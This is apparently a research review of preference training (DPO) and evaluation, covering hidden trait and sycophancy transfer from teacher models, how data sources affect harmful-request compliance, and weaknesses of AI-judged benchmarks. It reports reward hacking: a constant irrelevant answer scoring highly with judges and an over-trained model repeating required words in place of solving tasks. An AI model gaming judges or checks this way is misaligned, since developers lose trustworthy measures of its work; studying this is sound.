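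The student and the judge were two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The student had no special instructions and wrote five continuations of a series of numbers. The judge had instructions to love a particular animal, such as cats. For each continuation, the team calculated how much these instructions raised the probability the judge assigned to it. The continuation with the largest increase became the chosen answer, and the one with the smallest became the rejected answer. The team then trained the student on up to 30,000 such pairs, none of which mentioned an animal.

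The team then asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 multiple-choice questions and measured the probability it gave each option. They compared a student trained on the judge's labels with one trained on the same labels reversed. With DPO, the two students' preference for the judge's animal differed by 13.3 points for cats, 13.2 for lions and only 1.4 for pandas. With SFT on the chosen sequences, the differences were 1.2 to 2.3 points. For cats and lions, the two cases with a clear effect, DPO transferred the preference more strongly than SFT, as it had with sycophancy.

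The abstract's claim that such traits "even strengthen across iterative alignment rounds" held only for SFT, where a second round raised the difference for lions from 2.3 to 3.7 points. A second round of DPO weakened the effect for all three animals.

The experiment makes it unusually easy for the judge to pass on its preference. It ranks five answers by exact probabilities, which a normal judge never reports, and picks the highest and lowest, which conveys more information than a choice between two. When Magistrali and colleagues used a judge that compared two answers and stated its choice, instructing it to love an animal no longer had the intended effect. In comparisons between the two students, the one trained on the judge's labels had the stronger preference on 0% of the questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, all below the 50% expected by chance. A judge that had been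 trained to love the animal gave mixed results. The team also used the same model in both roles and did not test judges from another family, so the risk in ordinary training with a separate judge remains uncertain.

*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) provides some evidence from real preference data. Most models answer Nike when asked to name a brand of running shoe, but tend to answer Brooks when asked to recommend one. In a choice between the brand that models usually name and the one they usually recommend, DPO raised the probability of the recommended brand by 24 points in Olmo 3's smaller model, 16 in its larger one and 11 in *Tulu 3*'s. The preference data contain almost no brands. A search of the requests for recommendations among Olmo 3's 260,000 pairs found only three chosen answers that named the brand models usually recommend.

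In *Tulu 3*, where GPT-4o had rated the answers, DPO moved the student's picks about 8 points towards GPT-4o's favourites, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14. Parikh used a later version of GPT-4o than the one that had labelled the data, so the match is approximate. Olmo 3's students showed no clear movement towards Qwen3 32B's favourites. That result does not rule out the ratio explanation, under which a student moves towards whatever Qwen3 32B recommends more often than Qwen3 0.6B does. This may not be Qwen3 32B's favourite.

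### Choosing the teachers and testing the student

Blank and colleagues recommend drawing chosen and rejected answers from models with similar rates of sycophancy. They suggest having a judge compare answers from a large pool of models. The models' individual habits then partly cancel, as Curci and colleagues argued about differences in style. In Olmo 3, the judged pairs raised sycophancy by about 9 points, compared with more than 20 for the contrast pairs. The judged pairs may still have raised it because the more capable models in the pool tended to be more sycophantic and also wrote most of the winning answers.

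This remedy brings back the strong judge that contrast pairs were meant to replace. Dropping the contrast pairs would also have lowered the development model's average from 60.4 to 57.4.

A developer who wants to avoid using a judge can choose two teachers that are more closely matched. Training the student to prefer Qwen3 32B's answers over Qwen3 14B's left it at 15.8%, not far above its starting point. But two good models may differ too little in quality to teach the student much. Blank and colleagues report only MMLU scores for the students trained on these pairs, so they don't show how much of the improvement in mathematics would remain.

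A better pair would have one model that is clearly more capable but no more sycophantic than the other. For example, OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter version gives in less often than its 7-billion-parameter version, and the student trained on that pair gave in slightly less often than before training. However, matching teachers on sycophancy doesn't remove their other differences. The two Qwen 2.5 models used to make Geng and colleagues' best dataset, for instance, differed in how well they resisted jailbreaks.

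Inspecting the preference data may eventually become a useful safeguard. Hu and colleagues recovered descriptions of hidden traits from such data, but they had deliberately selected the data to carry those traits, and they leave accidental cases like Olmo 3's to future work. For now, testing the student is more dependable. A check of the teachers' sycophancy rates would not have flagged the pairing of Qwen3 14B over 4B, and the problem appeared only in the finished student. The two-turn test needs no judge because a program can read the answer letters, and running it before and after DPO shows what that stage changed.

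## A model's own answers compared with answers from several models: the effect on safety

In Olmo 3, the student picked up sycophancy from answers that two other models had written. A student that writes both answers in each pair cannot pick up another writer's habits from them, though the model that ranks the answers still influences it. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether self-generated pairs make a model safer, meaning less likely to comply with harmful requests. Self-generated pairs produced the safest version of each of the six students.

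### Seven kinds of preference data

The students were two versions each of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All of them first went through SFT on 50,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. The team then took 10,000 prompts from the safety dataset and built seven sets of pairs:

- **Own answers:** the student writes several answers, and a reward model picks the best and the worst.
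- **Pool of 6:** a reward model picks from the answers of all six students.
- **Pool of 11:** the pool also includes GPT-4o and four larger open models.
- **GPT-4o over own:** GPT-4o's answer is always the chosen one and the student's is always the rejected one.
- **Larger over own:** the same, with a larger open model in place of GPT-4o.
- **Human choice over own:** the same, with the answer that people preferred in the original dataset.
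- **Human pairs:** the original dataset's pairs, with their human labels.

After DPO, each student answered 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. One request was for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (least harmful) to 5. The attack success rate is the percentage of answers that scored 5.

| Preference data | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Average |
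|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14 |
| Pool of 11 | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22 |
| Human pairs | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 26 |
| Pool of 6 | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28 |
| GPT-4o over own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 54 |
| Larger over own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 55 |
| Human choice over own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 57 |

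Self-generated pairs also gave the safest students when the team repeated the experiment with harmful prompts from HH-RLHF.

To measure the effect on general ability, the team trained the students on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and gave them five tests of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness. The source of the answers made almost no difference to the average scores, which ranged from 56% to 58% for Llama 3.1 and were 63% for Qwen2.5 in every condition. According to the abstract, data from several models "enhances performance" on these tasks, but the results don't show this. The tests are also a poor measure of the quality of written answers, which is what preference training mainly changes.

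### What the comparison can support

The three conditions in which the student's own answer always loses did far worse than the rest. The lead of self-generated pairs over the pool of 11 is less certain, because for three of the six students it was only two or three points, or two or three answers out of 100.

A second measure, which counts an answer as harmful unless it contains a stock refusal phrase such as "I cannot", reverses that lead. By this measure, the pool of 11 did better than self-generated pairs for five students and tied for the sixth, with average harmful-answer rates of 36% for the pool and 54% for self-generated pairs. The two measures sometimes differ widely. For example, Mistral v0.3 trained on its own answers had a rate of 68% by keywords and 3% by GPT-4o's judgment. GPT-4o's judgment is probably more accurate, because a model can refuse without using a stock phrase.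 However, a student could score well with GPT-4o by giving vague or irrelevant answers, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether the students still helped with harmless requests.

Only the self-generated pairs and the two pools use the same ranking method. Among these, adding GPT-4o and the larger models to the pool lowered the average rate from 28% to 22%, so answers from stronger models are not inherently harmful.

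In the three worst conditions, nobody ranked the answers. The students had already learned from safety data, so many of their own answers were presumably refusals. Always marking those answers as rejected would train the students to refuse less, even where the other answer was no safer. The two conditions with human-chosen answers support this explanation. They use the same prompts and chosen answers, but the average rate is 26% when the rejected answer comes from the dataset and 57% when it comes from the student.

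The paper also describes versions in which a reward model ranks the student's answer against one from GPT-4o or a larger model. Their results would have helped separate the effect of bad labels from the effect of pairing answers from different models, but the full table of safety results omits them. The table also omits the students' scores before DPO, so it doesn't show whether the worst datasets made the students less safe or just failed to make them safer.

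### Learning a style instead of safety

Wang and colleagues blame a style shortcut, similar to the one Curci and colleagues later proposed, in which the student model learns to tell which of the two models wrote an answer instead of learning what makes an answer safe.

Suppose a user asks how to read a colleague's private messages. GPT-4o writes the chosen answer: "I can't help with that, but I'm happy to explain how to protect your own account." The student writes the rejected one: "No. Those messages are private, and you would need your colleague's permission." Both are harmless refusals, but the chosen one is friendlier and offers other help, so the student can reduce its loss by becoming friendlier. It could then comply with the next harmful request in a friendly tone. Training on this pair also makes the student's own refusal less likely.

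A style shortcut can also weaken the signal from pairs that do differ in safety. The margin in the DPO loss can be split, as a simplification, into two parts:

$$m = m_{\text{style}} + m_{\text{safety}}$$

If style alone raises the margin $m$ from 0 to 4, the pair's weight in the update, $\sigma(-m)$, falls from 0.5 to about 0.018. The student then learns very little more from that pair, even if it has not yet learned why the chosen answer is safer.

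Pairs of a model's own answers offer less of a shortcut than pairs from several models. The same model writes both answers, so a friendly tone is equally likely in either before the reward model ranks them. The tone can predict the label only if the reward model favours it or something it tends to accompany.

Answers pooled from several models fall in between, because each model writes some chosen answers and some rejected ones. But Curci and colleagues point out that mixing models helps only if it happens within each kind of prompt. If the chosen answers to harmful requests nearly always come from the same few models, their style still distinguishes chosen from rejected answers for these requests, even if it does not across the whole dataset.

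### Evidence for the shortcut

The training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps when GPT-4o's answers were the chosen ones, but fell slowly with self-generated pairs. A linear classifier could tell GPT-4o's answers from the student's almost perfectly, but was less accurate on self-generated pairs. Across all the datasets, the safest students were trained on pairs that were moderately easy to separate. Pairs that were very hard to separate gave worse results, perhaps because the two answers hardly differed in safety.

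These measurements show only that the student could have used a shortcut. A classifier could also separate the answers easily if one side were consistently safer. Wang and colleagues therefore tried to remove possible cues from the pairs with human-chosen answers and retrained a student whose attack success rate had been 51%. The rate was 49% after matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers, 60% after removing stray formatting, and 53% after keeping only pairs whose answers were equally relevant. With 100 prompts, all of these changes could be due to chance.

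The team concludes that subtler features must be responsible. That is possible, but all three controls kept the student's own answer as the rejected one in every pair.

The training settings may have worsened the problem. Wang and colleagues used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and three passes over the data in every condition. Curci and colleagues found that data from a single pair of models needed a lower learning rate than data from many models with a judge. At higher rates, some student models ended up worse than before DPO. Easily separated pairs might therefore do less damage with gentler training, such as a lower learning rate.

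### Other comparisons of on-policy and off-policy data

Tajwar and colleagues had already argued in 2024 for using the student's own answers. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on the SafeRLHF data with Llama 2 7B. After DPO on the dataset's own pairs, the student gave safe answers 71.8% of the time. When the student wrote new answers and a reward model labelled them, the rate reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two.

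However, the safer models were less helpful. On a scale where a public reference model scores 0, helpfulness fell from −1.6 to about −3.3. Reinforcement learning with PPO, in which the student also writes its own answers, reached 99.5% safety with a helpfulness score of +1.7. So training a model on its own answers does not have to make it less helpful.

The choice of pairs also affected the rate. Removing pairs whose two answers had the same safety label raised it to as much as 95.8% without adding any new answers. Such pairs, like the two refusals about private messages, contain no clear safety difference for the student to learn.

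Xu and colleagues also explain why a fixed dataset can leave gaps. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain only the information that A is better than B. If the student writes A with probability $a$ and B with probability $b$, and the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

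This is zero whenever $b = 0$, whether $a$ is 100% or 10%. When $a$ is 10%, the student writes C 90% of the time, and C could be harmful. If the student writes new answers between rounds, C will appear among them and the ranker can reject it. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) warns that training on fixed data may also reinforce bad habits of the model that supplied the answers.

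Results from 2026 are mostly similar, though few concern safety. *CroCo* (2026) trained the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM on multilingual tasks. DPO on the model's own answers improved it in 10 of 14 settings. With answers from the smaller aya-3B, the gains never exceeded 1.7 points and were often zero or slightly negative. The paper concludes that the source of the answers matters and not their quality, but it tested only one outside model, which was smaller, so its results cannot separate the two effects.

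*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two sources of refusals used as the preferred answers in training a 1.9-billion-parameter chatbot for the video site Bilibili. Refusals written by people made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities, but refusals the model wrote itself, when prompted to refuse, did not. The report gives no figures for this comparison.

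The team's explanation is that the model would have been unlikely to write the human refusals itself. Their content may matter too. In the published example, the human refusal to explain how to make a computer virus is a stock apology that would fit any question. The model's own refusal explains why viruses are harmful and suggests ways to protect a computer. A student that learns to prefer the stock apology gets little help in deciding which questions to refuse.

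Self-generated pairs can also contain shortcuts. *Icon²* (2025) describes this risk for pairs in which a model writes the chosen answer under an instruction to be helpful and the rejected one under an instruction to be unhelpful. The chosen answer may be full of polite phrases and the rejected one curt, so the model may learn only to be polite. Li and colleagues' method carries a similar risk, because only the chosen answers were written under an instruction to refuse.

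### Choosing two answers from hundreds

A student can write hundreds of answers to a prompt, so developers must choose two. They usually pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that this works less well when there are many answers to choose from. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2% with 5 answers per prompt and 46.9% with 20, but fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

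The rejected answer caused the problem. For each prompt, the team calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the reward model's scores, then picked rejected answers at different points in the range. The table shows the results with 400 answers per prompt, where the chosen answer was always the highest-scoring one.

| Score of the rejected answer | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
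| Lowest of all | 42.0% |
| Near $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.1% |
| Near $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.3% |
| Near $\mu$ | 48.2% |
| Near $\mu + \sigma$ | 42.3% |
| Near $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.4% |

Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting an answer that scores $\mu - 2\sigma$, but anything from there up to the mean worked almost as well. Their practical rule is to reject the worst of five random answers and choose the best of all the answers. If the scores follow a bell curve, the worst of five averages only about $1.2\sigma$ below the mean. Avoiding the extremes and very small gaps seems to matter more than the exact point.

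In Xiao and colleagues' study, pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one gave the lowest training loss but not the best student. Wang and colleagues saw the same mismatch with GPT-4o's answers, but Xiao and colleagues' student wrote both answers in each pair, so easy pairs can be a problem even when they come from one model. The worst of 400 answers may have an obvious fault, such as endless repetition, and the student may learn only to avoid that fault. Xiao and colleagues instead suggest that the student overfits to statistical outliers. They measured chat quality, not safety, so the best choice of pairs for safety data could be different.

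Some developers filter self-generated preference pairs. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), each model wrote several answers, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored them. For safety data, the team kept a pair only if the better answer scored above 3 out of 5 and at least one point higher than the other. They also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

### Why contrasts between models can help reasoning and harm safety

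Training on answers from two different models improved reasoning in Olmo 3 and in the delta learning experiments. Models other than the student wrote both answers in these experiments, so, unlike in the worst conditions in *More is Less*, the training did not mark the student's own answers as worse.

Style and quality may also be harder to separate in reasoning. A capable model tends to set out its steps clearly, and a student model that copies this may solve more problems. This may explain the gains in science and coding in *Decomposing the Delta*. Lee and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b rate how well each step in a solution followed from the last. On a five-point scale, the chosen answers' lead over the rejected ones grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points as stronger models wrote the chosen answers. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in reasoning quality worked about as well as training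 on all 16,500.

The same habits can do damage when a request is harmful, because a clear and detailed answer is then worse than a vague one. Geng and colleagues' jailbreak tests also showed that the more capable model in a pair is not always the safer one.

Both explanations are conjecture. A direct test would train the same student models twice, once on pairs of answers from one model and once on pairs from several. The same reward model would rank every pair, and the student's own answers would be preferred as often as they were rejected. The test would then measure the students' reasoning and their answers to both harmful and harmless requests.

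## What the instruction-following benchmarks can show

Most of the experiments described so far measured general chat quality and instruction following, and few measured safety. The case for replacing a strong teacher often rests on differences of a few points on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench or IFEval. An AI judge scores the first three, and a program scores IFEval. Training a model on a single dataset can raise one kind of score and lower the other.

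### How AlpacaEval 2 produces a win rate

AlpacaEval 2 compares the tested model's answers with baseline answers from GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge. For each prompt, the judge reads the two answers in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities over 805 prompts, so a model that wrote exactly like the baseline would score 50%.

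The raw win rate depends heavily on response length. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

They correct for this with a logistic regression fitted to the judge's choices. It predicts the chance that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on prompt $x$ as

$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\!\big(\Delta\ell / s\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

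Here $\Delta\ell$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of this difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline. The regression estimates the other quantities. Because $\tanh$ levels off, a length difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of two as only 0.96. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the prompts gives the length-controlled win rate.

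Suppose the model and prompt terms add to −0.5 for some prompt, and a longer answer adds 0.5. The regression then predicts a 50% chance of winning. Without the length term, the predicted chance falls to 38%.

With this correction for length, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and detailed versions. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Models that write short answers gained the most, with GPT-4's June 2023 version, for example, rising from 15.8% to 30.2%. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding student had a higher raw win rate than that version, but its answers were more than twice as long, so length may explain its lead.

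Length control does not remove the effect completely. The June 2023 GPT-4 scored 21.6% when prompted to be concise and 33.8% when prompted to be detailed. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored between 23% and 29% depending on its target length. Some of this variation may reflect real quality, since a fuller answer can be more useful. But a lead of three or four points means little if the two student models produce answers of different lengths.

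### How Arena-Hard and MT-Bench differ

Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 Turbo rated each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for expert knowledge, and the team sampled 500 prompts from the topics with high ratings. The judge first writes its own solution, then rates on a five-point scale how strongly it prefers one of two answers. It judges each pair of answers in both orders, which gives 1,000 judgments per model.

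In MT-Bench's usual form, GPT-4 scores each answer out of 10 without comparing it to a baseline answer. Each question has a follow-up, so a model might first write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A.

Li and colleagues compared the three benchmarks using 20 leading models from April 2024. For each benchmark, they calculated how many pairs of models it separated with non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals.

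| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 typical requests | 500 difficult requests | 80 two-turn questions |
| Comparison | GPT-4 Turbo's answer | An answer from GPT-4's March 2023 version | None |
| Pairs of models told apart | 83.2% | 87.4% | 22.6% |

MT-Bench is therefore poorly suited to comparing two versions of one student. Arena-Hard is better, but its basic form rewards style. When the team told Llama 3.1 70B to answer in more detail, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. The team then added length, headings, bold text and lists to the statistical model that computes the scores. With this style control, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7.

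### Errors that a judge can make

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also found several ways to mislead it and other judges from 2023:

- **Order:** With two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. An early version of Claude did so 24% of the time.
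- **Padding:** The team lengthened 23 answers by repeating a list in other words. GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded version in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%.
- **Mathematics:** In 14 of 20 tests, GPT-4 accepted a wrong solution, sometimes to a problem that it could solve itself. With a reference solution to compare against, it did so in 3 of 20.

Newer models are far better at mathematics, but the standard judge for AlpacaEval 2 is still a model from 2023.

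A more drastic test used one fixed text as the answer to every prompt. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that this text, which was unrelated to the prompts, reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. A high score is therefore possible without any useful answers. This was a deliberate attack, and there is no sign that any of the students in the experiments above did anything similar. But training that repeatedly selects for a judge's approval could lead a model to exploit the same weakness in milder ways, so someone should always read a sample of the answers.

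### Preference leakage: when the teacher is also the examiner

GPT-4 models usually judge these benchmarks, and they also wrote or ranked much of the training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge favours models trained on data from either the judge itself or a related model.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The team trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B to imitate the answers of each of these teacher models. The teachers then judged students of different teachers against each other on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

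Let $w_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of teacher $i$. The preference leakage score for two teachers is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{ii} - a_i}{a_i} + \frac{w_{jj} - a_j}{a_j}\right), \qquad a_i = \frac{w_{ii} + w_{ij}}{2}$$

where $a_j$ is defined in the same way for the other student. Suppose that GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%. The average is 50%, so the first fraction is 10/50, or 20%. If Gemini favours its own student equally, the score is 20%. The table gives the averages over both benchmarks.

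| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large scores involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have such similar preferences that each rates the other's student about as highly as its own. The score measures disagreement between two judges, so it cannot show which judge is closer to human opinion.

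Using a different judge from the same family reduces the problem. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9%. With older models from the same families, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0, it was only 2.8%. GPT-4o also rated the *Tulu 3* preference data, and GPT-4 Turbo judges AlpacaEval 2.

An intermediate teacher offered little protection. When the team trained new students on answers written by the first students, the score was still 19% to 22%. A small open teacher may therefore pass on a frontier model's style if it learned from that model's outputs, and developers often do not disclose whether it did.

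The training method also mattered. In a test where the teachers only ranked pairs of answers and the students learned from those rankings through DPO, the score was 5.2%. This is reassuring for developers who use a frontier model only as a labeller. Li and colleagues did not test pairs in which the related model had written the chosen answers.

The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers. But a small trained classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the answers still had distinctive features. In another test, an independent model rewrote the answers before the judges saw them. Removing stylistic features cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting cut it to 9.8%. The bias was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger on writing and programming.

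Leakage matters especially for claims about AI-generated preference data, because one model may write the answers, rank them and grade the trained student. The student's score could then rise simply because it has learned to match that model's preferences. If a study trains one student on human labels and another on GPT-4's, then uses GPT-4 to grade both, the bias favours the AI labels.

In Geng and colleagues' main comparison, the bias should have favored the original *Tulu 3* data, because only that data had GPT-4o's ratings. Yet the student trained on the small models' pairs did slightly better on AlpacaEval 2, so leakage from those ratings is unlikely to explain its success.

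A second judge from an unrelated model family is a simple check on a judge's bias towards its own family. On Arena-Hard, combining GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced this bias and slightly improved agreement with Chatbot Arena. *Preference Leakage* found that warning a judge about the bias did not help, but adjusting its verdicts with a separate set of examples cut the paper's measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3.

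### IFEval and IFBench: constraints that a program can check

IFEval scores answers with a program instead of a judge. One prompt is to give the builder, location and year of the first artificial ice rink in fewer than 487 words. Zhou and colleagues published a sample answer that names John Gamgee, London and 1876, and it passes because it is under the word limit. It would also pass with the wrong builder, because the program counts words and does not check facts.

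Even simple checks can be scored in different ways. If a prompt asks for an email that ends with a certain sentence, a model may put that sentence in bold, and the formatting marks break an exact match. IFEval therefore has a strict score and a loose one, which also accepts an answer if it passes after the program removes formatting marks or the first or last line. Each score can count single instructions or whole prompts. A model that follows each instruction 90% of the time, independently, will follow every instruction in a three-instruction prompt only about 73% of the time. This makes it hard to compare results from papers that use different versions of the score.

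The tests are also small. A score of 82% on 541 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and a score of 30% on IFBench's 300 prompts has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Running two models on the same prompts cancels part of this error, but a difference of one or two points is still weak evidence that one model is better.

The larger problem with IFEval is that developers know its 25 kinds of instruction and train for them. By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80%, according to Pyatkin and colleagues. Their IFBench uses constraints that models were unlikely to have been trained on, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models at the time, including Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it.

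Training a model heavily to meet automatically checked constraints can make its answers much worse. Pyatkin and colleagues started with the 8-billion-parameter *Tulu 3* model after DPO and used reinforcement learning to reward it whenever a program confirmed that it had met a constraint.

| | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After training on checkable rewards | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
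| The same, with a reward model for overall quality | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

In one example, a prompt contained a problem about the best price for potted flowers and required certain words in the answer. The over-trained model wrote the required words in bold over and over instead of solving the problem. An AI judge can detect this failure, but a program that only looks for those words cannot. Adding the reward model preserved most of the AlpacaEval score but lost much of the gain on IFBench.

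Preference pairs can also teach constraints, though less effectively than reinforcement learning. The team trained the SFT version of the model separately with DPO and with reinforcement learning, using the same prompts and checking programs. It scored 76.9 on IFEval after DPO and 85.8 after reinforcement learning. The IFBench scores were closer, at 25.2 and 28.6. The hardest prompts yielded few usable pairs, whereas reinforcement learning can keep sampling new answers to them.

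### Olmo 3: a doubled win rate and no gain on IFEval

Olmo 3 is the clearest example of the two kinds of benchmark diverging, because Ettinger and colleagues report both after every stage. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled. The last column for the 32-billion-parameter Think model gives the scores of Olmo 3.1, which was trained with reinforcement learning for longer.

| Model | Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
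|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| | IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| | IFBench | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
| 7B Think | AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| | IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| | IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| 32B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| | IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| | IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| 32B Think | AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |
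| | IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 93.8 |
| | IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 68.1 |

DPO nearly doubled the smaller Instruct model's win rate but barely changed its IFEval score, which rose by 0.3 points. Repeated IFEval runs of one model had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, and the 7B scores are averages of three runs, so this rise is noise. The smaller Think model's score fell by 2 points, which is more than the variation between runs would suggest, and the larger Think model's score also fell.

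The students still had room to improve, since reinforcement learning later raised their scores. A likelier reason is that they had already learned from SFT most of what they could learn about constraints from the pairs. The SFT data for Instruct contained more than 130,000 examples with precise constraints, while only about a sixth of the prompts in its preference data had any. The *Tulu 3* student started from a lower score, and preference training did raise its IFEval result. DPO also raised the IFBench scores of both Instruct models, so it can sometimes improve how well models follow constraints.

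The choice of benchmark can reverse the ranking of preference datasets. The table gives scores on two of the nine benchmarks included in the averages reported earlier for the development version of the smaller Instruct model.

| Preference data | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 23.8 | 83.2 |
| Old data for OLMo 2 | 35.2 | 84.5 |
| Judged pairs, worst answer rejected | 47.0 | 82.3 |
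| Contrast pairs from two Qwen3 models | 46.1 | 78.6 |
| Contrast pairs and judged pairs | 49.8 | 83.0 |

The old data gave the best IFEval score and the smallest gain on AlpacaEval 2. Contrast pairs almost matched the judged pairs on AlpacaEval 2 but lowered the IFEval score by 4.6 points. The AlpacaEval 2 results alone would suggest that model size can replace the judge with almost no loss in performance.

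Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect in the larger Think model. Extending it from 750 to 2,300 steps raised IFBench from 47.6 to 68.1, but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 74.2% to 69.1%, its level after SFT. In a smaller experiment, training on IFEval constraints alone also lowered AlpacaEval scores. Adding ordinary chat, with rewards from an AI judge, prevented most of the loss.

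Instruction-following scores and answer quality can also diverge outside preference training. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that training on a smaller, better set of SFT examples improved knowledge and answer quality, but training on all the data gave the best IFEval results.

### Which tests still separate models

IFEval no longer separates good models well. In the comparison Ettinger and colleagues published with Olmo 3.1, four models with 27 to 32 billion parameters scored between 85.4 and 86.5 on IFEval. On IFBench, the same models scored from 31.3 (Gemma 3) to 55.1 (Qwen3 VL). Olmo 3.1 Think scored 68.1 on IFBench, so the original finding of scores below 50% is out of date.

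IFBench will become less useful as a test, as IFEval did, if developers train for it. Olmo 3.1's training included tens of thousands of prompts with checkable constraints. None of IFBench's 58 constraints were among the training constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues released, but the same institute designed both sets. Olmo 3.1's lead may therefore partly reflect training on similar tasks.

Scores on AlpacaEval 2 still range widely, from 19.9% to 81.9% in the same comparison, but several models now beat its baseline most of the time. Its ranking also doesn't match results on other tests. Qwen 2.5 32B came first, ahead of its successor Qwen3 32B, which was better on almost every other test. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 scored 92.6 on MATH but only 26.2% on AlpacaEval 2. The benchmark can still detect large changes in the small students used in most of these experiments, but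 it is a poor guide to which of two strong models is more capable.

### What a gain says about substitution

A higher win rate is evidence that the judge prefers the student's answers. To support a claim that one kind of data can replace another, a study must compare two copies of the student, one trained on each kind. The answers should be of similar length, and the judge should be unrelated to the models that produced either dataset. If the copies tie, the cheaper data are an adequate substitute when training for general chat, at least by that judge's ratings.

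A tie on IFEval rules out a large loss in the student's ability to follow familiar constraints, and because a program scores the answers, a judge's preferences can't bias the result. IFBench is needed to test whether the student also follows new constraints. Neither benchmark checks whether an answer is true or useful, so a gain on these tests alone does not mean the student is a better assistant.

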